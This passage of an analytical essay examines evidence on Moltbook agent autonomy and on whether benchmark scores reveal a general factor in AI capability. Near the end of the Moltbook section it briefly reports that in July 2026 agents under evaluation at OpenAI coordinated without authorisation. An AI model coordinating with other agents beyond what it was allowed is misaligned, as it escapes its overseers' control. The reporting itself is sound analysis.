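The forum works like Reddit. Agents post, comment, vote, and set up communities on particular topics. Within days, accounts were debating whether they were conscious, and some had founded a religion called Crustafarianism, based on crustaceans and moulting. Others published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete or claimed to be inventing a secret language. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, who called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", a term for the point at which machine intelligence grows beyond human control. Andrej Karpathy,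 a former director of AI at Tesla, called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

These reactions make sense only if the agents came up with the material themselves.

### How agents joined and posted

Most agents ran on OpenClaw, a free harness that people install on their own computers. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how an agent joined. Its owner gave it an instruction file from Moltbook called skill.md, the agent registered with a single request, and the owner confirmed the account by email and with a post on X. The file also told the agent to add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a timer that wakes it at intervals. Each time it woke, the agent downloaded a checklist from the site and followed it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

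An agent could post for weeks without anyone prompting it, but it was still following text that people had written. The site's instructions suggested topics, including "start a discussion about AI/agent life". Owners could also describe an agent's personality and interests in a file called SOUL.md. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that an agent is more like a programmable persona than an independent actor, because its owner determines what it believes and which topics it takes up.

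An owner could also tell an agent to publish a particular text, and anyone with an account's access key could post without using a language model. Li cites a 404 Media investigation that found the site's exposed database let outsiders post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

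The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Most of those agents did nothing, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found only about 185,000 that posted or commented in the first eight months. Zerhoudi and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about ownership, because nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents controlled exactly one agent. But this doesn't establish that each agent belonged to a different person, since one person can open many X accounts, and 71.1% of the linked accounts had no description and still used the default picture.

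Li found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments collected up to 5 February, and that they posted almost all of theirs on that day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which suggests that one person was running them with a script. But their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so the script may have used a language model to write them.

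### Telling a schedule from a person

Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much of the activity came from people. An agent that wakes every four hours should post at fairly even intervals, while a person may prompt an agent at any time. Li measured how much the intervals varied with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by the mean interval.

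Suppose an account's posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart. The mean is 4 hours, and the intervals differ from it by 0, 0, 1 and 1. The average of the squared differences is 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.71 hours. The coefficient of variation is 0.71 / 4, or about 0.18. If the intervals are instead 0.1, 12, 0.4 and 3.5 hours, the mean is still 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 4.8 hours and the coefficient is about 1.2.

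Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% counted as human-influenced, and 29.9% were unclear. Of all 55,932 accounts in the data, about 2.7% counted as autonomous and 9.6% as human-influenced, and most of the rest had too few posts to classify.

Very even timing is good evidence that a program triggered the posts, although a person may still have chosen their content. Uneven timing is much weaker evidence of a person, because an unattended agent can easily produce it:

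- **Skipped turns.** The checklist let agents decide whether to post. An agent that wakes exactly every four hours but posts at random on one occasion in four has a coefficient of about 0.87, which puts it in the unclear group.
- **A new schedule.** Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two-week study, Moltbook changed the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every check for two days before the change and five days after it would have a coefficient of about 1.1, so Li would count it as human-influenced.
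- **Technical trouble.** The researchers behind *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran their own agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes. When sessions hit usage limits, they restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different frequency.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured the timing of the 100 most active accounts that were still running in March. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, but they typically acted again within four minutes, and the busiest produced 58,995 posts and comments, which no person could have typed. Li used only posts, while Zerhoudi and colleagues also counted comments, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that automated accounts can work in bursts.

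Contrary to Li's expectation, other signs of human involvement did not agree with the timing. Promotional language, phrases that suggest a completed task, and forced talk about being an AI were not significantly more common in irregular accounts, and the owners' X profiles did not differ significantly either. Li concludes that timing and content capture separate aspects of human influence. That is possible, since someone can schedule advertisements, but we would also expect this result if timing did not measure human influence well.

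Another sign of human involvement is that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, a finding cited in *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026). This suggests that owners were often prompting their agents, though some of the peak could have occurred because an agent running on a laptop stops when the laptop is closed.

Li acknowledges that the study has no accounts whose true status is known. Researchers could create some by registering a few hundred agents, letting half run without human prompts, and prompting the rest by hand. They could then measure how often the method misclassifies each kind.

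### The shutdown

Li tests the method mainly against what happened after the security breach, when Moltbook went offline and reset every account's access key. In the first six hours after it came back, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that accounts with people behind them returned first.

But every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand, including owners who then left it alone. An early return therefore shows that the owner was paying attention, but it doesn't show that the owner wrote the posts. Li also says in another passage that regular agents needed no reconfiguration and came back before the human operators did. The 36.9% is hard to reconcile with the 54.8% of accounts that Li classed as irregular elsewhere, though 87.7% would be high compared with either.

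The length of the shutdown is uncertain too. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the stated period, from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, is about 68 hours. Li's data include comments from 2 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around then, so the site may not have been offline for the whole period.

If there was a long gap, it would have distorted the measurements. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it. Its coefficient would be about 1.9 with a 68-hour gap and about 1.5 with a 44-hour gap. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second but not removing the gap. Agents that had posted before the shutdown and returned quickly would therefore tend to look human-influenced however regularly they posted, which may explain part of the 87.7%.

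### Where the viral episodes began

For each of six viral episodes, Li searched for the first post containing related keywords and checked the timing of posts by the account that wrote it. Li also compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Episode | First account's timing | Fall in share of content | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
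| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Anti-human manifestos | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li stresses that none of the six came from a clearly autonomous account. However, only four of the first accounts had enough posts to classify, and only 15.3% of all classifiable accounts counted as autonomous. Four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time, so the finding is almost no evidence that viral posts had a different origin from ordinary ones.

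The declines are not much more informative. Talk of "my human" fell more than four of the other themes did, and Li attributes that fall to a disruption of the site's suggestions rather than to the absence of people. The others could have fallen for similar reasons, or because the site filled up with other material.

Li also judges some posts by their style. The first Crustafarian post read, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain", and Li takes its absurd humour as a mark of human writing. But current models can write this kind of joke quite easily, especially when prompted to talk about life as an agent. A person may well have been behind the post, but we can't tell from its style.

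Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. The security failures and fake screenshots show that people could have staged the famous episodes and did stage some of the evidence. The 54.8% figure is much less certain, and it does not measure the share of Moltbook that people wrote.

In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) presents case studies of three agents and argues that their machine signatures rule out the possibility that a human was controlling them. These agents wrote about their own memory files and limits, and the posts she studied borrow ideas from human culture. In one case, the method that Islamic scholars use to authenticate sayings of the Prophet, by tracing who passed them on, became a procedure for checking whether software was safe. This clever use of an old idea is better evidence of ability than the founding of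 a joke religion. But even if no human typed the posts, the idea could have come from the owner's files or from similar comparisons in the training text.

### Did the agents form a society?

Other researchers asked whether the accounts behaved like a community, regardless of who wrote the posts. De Marzo and colleagues analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months. Overall activity resembled that of human forums in several respects. A few posts attract huge discussions while most attract very little, and a ten-hour-old post receives new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post.

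On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it gets only about six times as many. In Moltbook discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies is typically three comments, however large the discussion is.

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, explains that Moltbook's overall resemblance to human social networks means little, because very unequal activity and short chains of connection between members also occur in many networks that are not social. A feed that puts new and popular posts at the top could produce much of the pattern by itself, even if each agent only responded to the first post it saw.

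Holtz found that in Moltbook's first three and a half days, 93.5% of comments received no reply and 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others. When one agent had replied to another, the second had also replied to the first only about 20% of the time. Later studies with more accounts found that this rate was about 1% to 3%, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts.

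In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found little reciprocity, but they argue that agents developed shared norms and enforced them. They studied 189 communities with at least 100 posts each and found a recognisable style of post in 130 of them. Their evidence of enforcement is the response to a flood of automated posts that created tokens for trading. Of the 886 distinct posts they found discussing the flood outside the cryptocurrency communities, 305 were complaints.

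These complaints are probably the best sign that agents noticed what was happening around them. They don't seem to amount to enforcement, because Feng and colleagues don't show that any spammer stopped. Their data included nearly 600,000 token posts, or about 2,000 for every complaint. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforced norms, and counted only 1,084 downvotes among 6.7 million comments.

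The studies also disagree about whether agents respond to approval. Feng and colleagues report that agents, especially popular ones, post more after their most upvoted post. But they measured the share of an agent's posts that came after that one, which would also be high if early posts attracted more votes. Early posts plausibly did, because the share of posts receiving any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% after the schedule changed on 5 February.

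A separate team, Li, Li and Zhou (2026), found in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that agents' posts did not adapt to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. No account stayed influential for long, and the agents never came to agree on which accounts or posts mattered. The researchers call this "interaction without influence" and attribute changes in an agent's writing to its model or its original prompt. Their study tests whether agents affect one another more directly than the crowd statistics do, and its result is hard to reconcile with claims of an emerging society.

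### Ability and instructions

Archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files help explain some of this behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six changes to the files. Around 1 March, a new checklist told agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. It also told them to upvote whatever they enjoyed, and the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. Earlier files had recommended upvoting, but not as a step in the checklist.

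After a limit on new accounts took effect on 8 February, their average number of actions on the first day fell by 88%. This drop doesn't show that the agents understood the limit, since a site can enforce one whether or not they do. The other comparisons are also rough, because thousands of new agents were joining and several rules sometimes changed at once.

The checklist did not tell agents to look for replies to their own posts until the March revision, so their earlier silence is weak evidence that they couldn't hold a conversation and better evidence that they rarely took the initiative to start one. The revision made replying the top priority, but agents returned to only 12.7% of the threads they had started in the next four days, compared with 13.1% before. Although four days is a short time, this suggests that the missing instruction wasn't the only cause of their silence.

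Even if unattended agents wrote every viral post, writing them took less ability than Musk's reaction implied. One model had to write an amusing announcement, and others had to reply in the same vein. Models' training data includes many parody religions and stories about rebellious machines, and GPT-3.5 could already improvise in Smallville from a page of notes. Moltbook does show that agents can follow a checklist, use a website and produce readable posts for months with little supervision. A stronger claim would need a difficult result that the instructions didn't request, such as a group of agents finding a way to stop the token spam.

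In July 2026, a group of agents under evaluation at OpenAI coordinated without authorisation, so the doubts about Moltbook don't show that agents can't coordinate.

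## Do good scores on many tests point to one general ability?

Each demonstration so far has its own possible explanation other than general intelligence, such as familiar phrases for the egg puzzle or practice on similar games for ARC-AGI-3. Good scores on many unrelated tests are harder to explain this way, because the model would seem to need a different shortcut for each test. If a model has a 50% chance of finding a shortcut on any given test, and these chances are independent, it will find shortcuts on all of ten tests only about 0.1% of the time.

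But the shortcuts a model uses on different tests may not be independent. Developers know which tests people will use and can prepare a model for all of them, and a huge training set may contain questions very similar to those in every test. High scores on many tests are therefore good evidence against luck or a single trick, but weaker evidence against broad preparation.

Researchers who want to know whether one ability lies behind many scores use factor analysis, the method that psychologists developed to study *g*.

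### One number for each model

The simplest version splits every score into three parts:

score = test average + (loading × general level) + remainder

A model's general level is the same on every test. A test's loading measures how strongly scores on it depend on that level. The remainder covers everything else that affects a score, including special talents, odd wording and luck.

Suppose four models take tests in maths, coding and puzzles (all the numbers are invented). The average scores are 60, 50 and 40, and the loadings are 10, 8 and 5. The remainders are in brackets.

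| Model | General level | Maths | Coding | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 41 (+1) | 32 (−2) | 32 (+2) |
| B | −1 | 48 (−2) | 46 (+4) | 33 (−2) |
| C | +1 | 72 (+2) | 54 (−4) | 43 (−2) |
| D | +2 | 79 (−1) | 68 (+2) | 52 (+2) |

Model D's coding score is 50 + (8 × 2) + 2 = 68. The general level explains about 97% of the variation in the table. The rest is a small difference in style, since B is better at coding, and C at maths, than their general levels predict.

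Researchers see only the scores, so they use a program to find the levels and loadings that best fit them. Some of the studies below use principal component analysis, a similar method that doesn't include a separate error term for each test.

A model's general level describes only how it differs from the other models. If every model gained 20 points in maths, the average maths score would rise, but their general levels would stay the same. If all four models had identical scores, there would be no general factor, however high the scores were.

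### Scores that rise and fall together

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) was one of the first large studies of this kind. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates to leave 591, and compared their scores on 12 tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match. A single factor explained 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in typical studies of people.

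They still declined to call this factor artificial general intelligence. Their tests were fairly similar to one another, which may have inflated the factor, and they expected true general intelligence to appear in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

Later studies found the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations with complete results on 12 benchmarks. The same model can appear in several configurations with different reasoning settings.

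| Study | Models or configurations | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The methods differ slightly, so small differences between the rows mean little. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its result partly as a limitation of current testing, because it suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing. If so, doing well on ten of them is less impressive than it sounds.

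The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. If a set contained nine maths tests and one test of tact, its largest factor would mostly reflect skill at maths. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, analysed a wider range of tests, including office work, video and games, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The largest component explained only about half the variation, although Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores, which may have affected the figure.

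Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. An early study of 29 models found three, while *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight using 60 models and 44 benchmarks. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such differences partly to sets of tests that don't cover the full range of relevant abilities. Zhu points out that the number also depends on the statistical rule for deciding which factors are large enough to keep.

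### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A fixed set of tests becomes less useful as models improve, because the best models all score near 100%. Epoch AI's index avoids this problem by putting models and benchmarks on the same scale, even when the models have not all taken the same tests. It uses a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The results of two models with no tests in common can still be linked through other models that took some of the same tests as each.

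Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores. Epoch AI then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale.

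ARC-AGI, for example, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model at 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying this gap by the slope gives about 0.97, which corresponds to an expected score of 72%. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same model has an expected score of 59%.

According to Epoch AI, the highest value on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Raising a benchmark score from 20% to 80% requires a gain of about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, the best models would make that improvement in under a year on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. A sudden jump on one benchmark can therefore occur while overall progress is steady.

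The index is good for comparing models and spotting changes in the rate of progress, but small differences are uncertain. For example, OpenAI's o3 scores 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and an earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3), so their intervals overlap.

Epoch AI says that a value on its index means nothing by itself, so no value marks the point at which a model has general intelligence. It also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low value despite being very capable in its field, and that developers can raise a model's value by optimising it for particular benchmarks. The index assumes a common factor, because its formula gives each model only one capability. The scores fit that assumption well, but this doesn't explain where the factor comes from.

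### What makes the scores rise together?

Krakauer distinguishes a statistical *g*, which summarises correlations between test scores, from a *g* that is a real mechanism causing those correlations. Psychologists have argued over this distinction for more than a century. Some think that scores correlate because different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities, or because abilities help one another to develop.

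Language models' scores on different tests may also rise together for commercial reasons. Epoch AI imagines a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and a "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately but customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Similarly, expensive hotels tend to have better beds, breakfasts and wifi, so ratings for all three rise together, but nobody thinks that one hidden ability produces them all.

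Epoch AI found a small sign that scores are contingent on developers' priorities in its second component, which it called "Claudiness". Several Claude models did better at computer use and office work than expected from their general level, but worse at vision and advanced maths. This matches the public impression of Anthropic's priorities. However, the component was only borderline significant, and the models that ranked highest on it were from 2024 and 2025.

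A direct test would be to train a model on one kind of task and measure the effect on others. The experiments with disguised test items described earlier are a small version of this test, and they gave mixed results.

### Separating ability from size

Larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so size could explain why a model that does well on one test also does well on others. Kearns tried to separate size from ability using 4,395 models with openly available weights, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. All had taken the same 19 multiple-choice tests, on tasks such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and following objects as people swap them.

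An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variation the tests shared. Model size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns suspected that the factor was largely a stand-in for size and built a "structured capabilities model" instead, in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. Each test also has its own error term, so that a confusing answer format doesn't count as a lack of ability. The scores follow an S-shaped curve that allows for guessing.

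The dominant factor then split into three, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first was strongest on simple counting and reading formulas, and it appeared in fairly small models. The second involved reasoning and sarcasm. The third involved keeping track of changes over many steps and appeared mostly in the largest models.

Kearns's results don't fully support his conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. When he fitted the S-shaped curve without size, he got almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The change in the curve must therefore have split the dominant factor, and including size made little difference. When he removed the effect of size from the scores directly, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of the common pattern remained.

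The method's predictions also suggest that size is only part of the explanation. Kearns left out each test in turn, fitted the relationship on the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the highest 20%. The average error was 3.56 using size alone and 1.16 using his method, which did better on all 19 tests. Models of the same size must therefore differ in ways that carry over from one test to another. An older method that also used the other tests had an error of 1.47. The difference from Kearns's method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single test.

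Developers of the most capable models rarely publish their sizes, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half the differences between models on the main factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error included no change. In Krakauer's smaller set, a similar adjustment lowered the share of all variation from 90% to 77%.

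So the common factor reflects more than newer models beating older ones. But adjusting for the date can't remove every common cause, since one company may spend far more on training than another in the same month. Newer models may also do better because their general ability has improved, in which case the adjustment removes some of the ability the tests are meant to measure.

### Do test scores predict practical work?

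If a common factor reflects a useful general ability, it should predict performance on tasks outside the tests used to find it. Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks were meant to resemble paid work. GDPval contains professional tasks, Terminal-Bench contains tasks on a computer's command line, and two versions of τ-Bench contain conversations in which the model has to use tools to help a customer. Zhu left out each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11.

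A simple average of the eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the missing scores, compared with 46% for the models' release date and size. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, though the advantage disappeared with another family of statistical methods. A general score is useful to someone choosing a model, but the eleven benchmarks always included the other three practical ones, so the result doesn't show that academic tests alone would predict practical work. Zhu also leaves open whether these benchmarks predict performance in real jobs.

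None of the 12 tests is a puzzle test like ARC-AGI. In Epoch AI's wider collection, models that did well on games and trick questions also tended to do well on practical programming. But on the Claudiness component, tests of office work and computer use had the opposite sign from VPCT, which asks where a rolling ball will end up. That may reflect the Claude models' weaker vision more than any conflict between physical reasoning and office work.

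The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is the time horizon from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is estimated to complete half the time. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of this horizon. A summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which developed the method behind the index, reports that the combined score explained more of the variation in METR's results than a typical single benchmark, which explained 62%. But each single-benchmark comparison covered at most 13 models.

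Such correlations also look stronger than they are. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Epoch AI points out that models so far apart in time will rank in a similar order on almost any test. A better study would test whether puzzle scores predict performance on practical work among models released within a few months of each other. GPT-6 Astra is a reason to doubt that they always do, since it improved hugely on ARC-AGI-3 but not on a broad index.

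None of the tests named in these studies scores a group of agents living or working together. τ-Bench comes closest, because the model deals with a simulated customer, but only one agent gets a score. One version, τ²-Bench, had the weakest connection to the other practical tests in Zhu's analysis, though the estimate was very uncertain. We therefore don't know whether a model's general level predicts how it would behave in a simulated town. Researchers could find out by running the same town with each of 20 or 30 models and comparing survival rates with scores on the index. Emergence World had only four single-model towns, which is too few.

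### Uneven abilities

The same model can score much higher on one test than on another. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer use. Most office workers would find the computer tasks much easier than the mathematics.

Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, because one test may be harder. Comparing models on the same test is more reliable. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the launch by the consultancy noze, reports that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to attack software, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The new version may be harder, but a drop this large also suggests that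 the first score depended partly on familiar material.

Language models also seem weak at learning from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it. In July 2026, they struggled to improve. This kind of learning is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, but the result came two months before Astra's release.

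Krakauer argues that abilities are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the general factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. By then, models were also scoring close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks, so there was little real variation left to measure.

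He also removed the general factor from five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation that the general factor had hidden, but the average would be about the same without specialisation. The five benchmarks had nearly equal loadings on the factor, so removing it was almost the same as subtracting each model's own average score. What remains of a model's five scores then adds up to roughly zero, and five quantities that do so have an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive correlation of 0.59 between the hardest mathematics and science benchmarks is better evidence of a separate strength.

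Models can have very uneven abilities even though their general factor is stronger than the one in people, because factor analysis compares models only with other models. A weakness they all share lowers the test average but does not change the general factor. For example, all nine models in the Puzzling Stack Exchange study failed the same 17 puzzles, so those puzzles could not help to tell the models apart. Similarly, if the four invented models all scored zero on inserting a plug with a robot hand, the general factor would still explain 97% of the variation in their scores.

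## Is narrow success progress toward general intelligence?

In 2023, Microsoft researchers tested GPT-4 on mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology, as well as the egg-stacking puzzle. It did well in these subjects, often at close to a human level, without special prompts for each one. Because of this breadth and depth, the researchers thought GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

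Breadth is the right thing to look for, and no single trick explains GPT-4's breadth. But the researchers took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, which covers planning and learning from experience as well as reasoning. They doubted how well GPT-4 could plan, and conceded that it arguably did not learn from experience, because its parameters stayed fixed after training. Calling GPT-4 an "incomplete" general intelligence allows for these gaps, but it also makes the claim hard to test, because in 2023 such a system would have looked much like a very large collection of narrow skills.

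### Should we judge models as we judge people?

In the Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) go further and conclude that AGI is already here. They use a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They don't require a machine to be perfect or good at everything, because no person is. We infer that other people understand things from how they talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that we should treat machines the same way.

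Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues say the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

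We have good reason to infer a person's general abilities from a few test results, because we already know which abilities people tend to have together. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly also follow a film, notice that a client is upset, and work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee machine, because nearly all adults can. We don't know nearly as well which abilities go together in language models. Treating people and models equally should therefore mean asking for equally strong evidence, which takes more tests for a model.

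The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar point in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* He says a quick look is normally enough to identify fruit in a shop, but not if you know that many people have been making imitations. He also argues that a giant table of stored answers, much like Chollet's example, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, so it is a poor explanation of any real model. The serious alternative explanations are templates and shortcuts, which researchers can test for.

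Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that the definition of general intelligence seems to shift. When critics object that models have no bodies, Chen and colleagues answer that we would call an alien intelligent even if it could only talk to us by radio. Story replies that such an alien might be intelligent and still not meet the original standard, which was being able to do almost everything a human mind can do. Chen and colleagues also mention Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. That is a good argument against requiring dexterity, but Hawking still understood how objects behave, which models have had trouble with.

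Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that different processes can produce the same answers. They describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons could also sort photographs they had never seen, but nobody took this as a sign of flexible reasoning. In a more recent experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often gave the same ratings. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still tended to answer confidently.

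Chen and colleagues point out that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. But the news experiment compared people and models on the same task, and the models handled uncertainty worse. A test on which every question has a clear answer would not reveal this difference. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing when they cite workplace automation studies from 2025 and earlier, because models have improved a great deal since then.

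Some critics reject the whole approach. Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) traces the Nature argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of. People who reject functionalism may deny that any behaviour is enough for real thought. Their objection doesn't settle whether a model has general intelligence in the sense used here, which concerns only what the model can do.

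### The monkey and the moon

Even a broad ability might not lead to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus warned against the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that AI research has been on a continuous path to its goal since it began, so any improvement is progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing brings the monkey a few metres closer, but it can't reach the moon by getting better at climbing.

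The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's 2021 list of fallacies about AI begins with treating narrow success as progress toward general intelligence. People had hailed Deep Blue, the quiz-playing program Watson and GPT-3 as steps toward much more general AI. Like Dreyfus, she expected the obstacle to be common sense, the everyday knowledge that people rarely state.

Language models have progressed more broadly than Deep Blue did. Training on text has improved many abilities at once, including some that are close to common sense, such as finding a substitute for a missing tool. But a method can improve steadily and still reach its limit short of general intelligence. Success at tasks that developers were not working towards would be better evidence of progress toward it, but the record on such tasks is mixed. GPT-6 Astra improved enormously at the ARC-AGI-3 games without improving on a broad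 index.

The first-step fallacy is therefore a good objection to treating progress as a guarantee, but it gives no reason to think that language models in particular will stall. Chollet's distinction between having a skill and acquiring one efficiently suggests why they might. If developers get each skill by supplying more knowledge and practice, a system with a hundred skills may be just as slow to learn the next one.

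Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who reached the same level in a year. That is true of chess, but if you needed someone to learn an unfamiliar game by Friday, you would choose the faster learner. Learning speed matters to general intelligence because the definition includes unfamiliar tasks. A stronger reply is that Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, though the doubts about practice apply to that result too.

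### Is there one thing to progress toward?

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that minds can be placed along a line, though phrases like "closer to general intelligence" suggest they can. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and argues that any way of reducing this to one number would be arbitrary. It notes that even a forecast of exponential growth in intelligence needs such a number for its vertical axis.

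Suppose a model scores 95 in mathematics and 20 in housework, while a person scores 40 and 90 (the numbers are invented). If both subjects count equally, the person averages 65 and the model 57.5. If mathematics counts double, the model averages 70 and the person about 57. We can't determine the right weighting from these scores, or from the common factor in test results, because the studies of that factor compared models only with one another.

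But some comparisons don't depend on how we weight the tasks. If a new model is at least as good as an old one at everything and better at some things, it has made progress. Today's models are surely better than GPT-3.5 at almost any task. Comparing them with people is harder, because people are much better at some things and much worse at others. One view is that there is no such thing as general intelligence, even in humans. Chen and colleagues call this view coherent and interesting but set it aside because it has little connection to most discussion of AI. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that researchers would have clearer goals if they stopped aiming at AGI.

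### The September 2026 declarations

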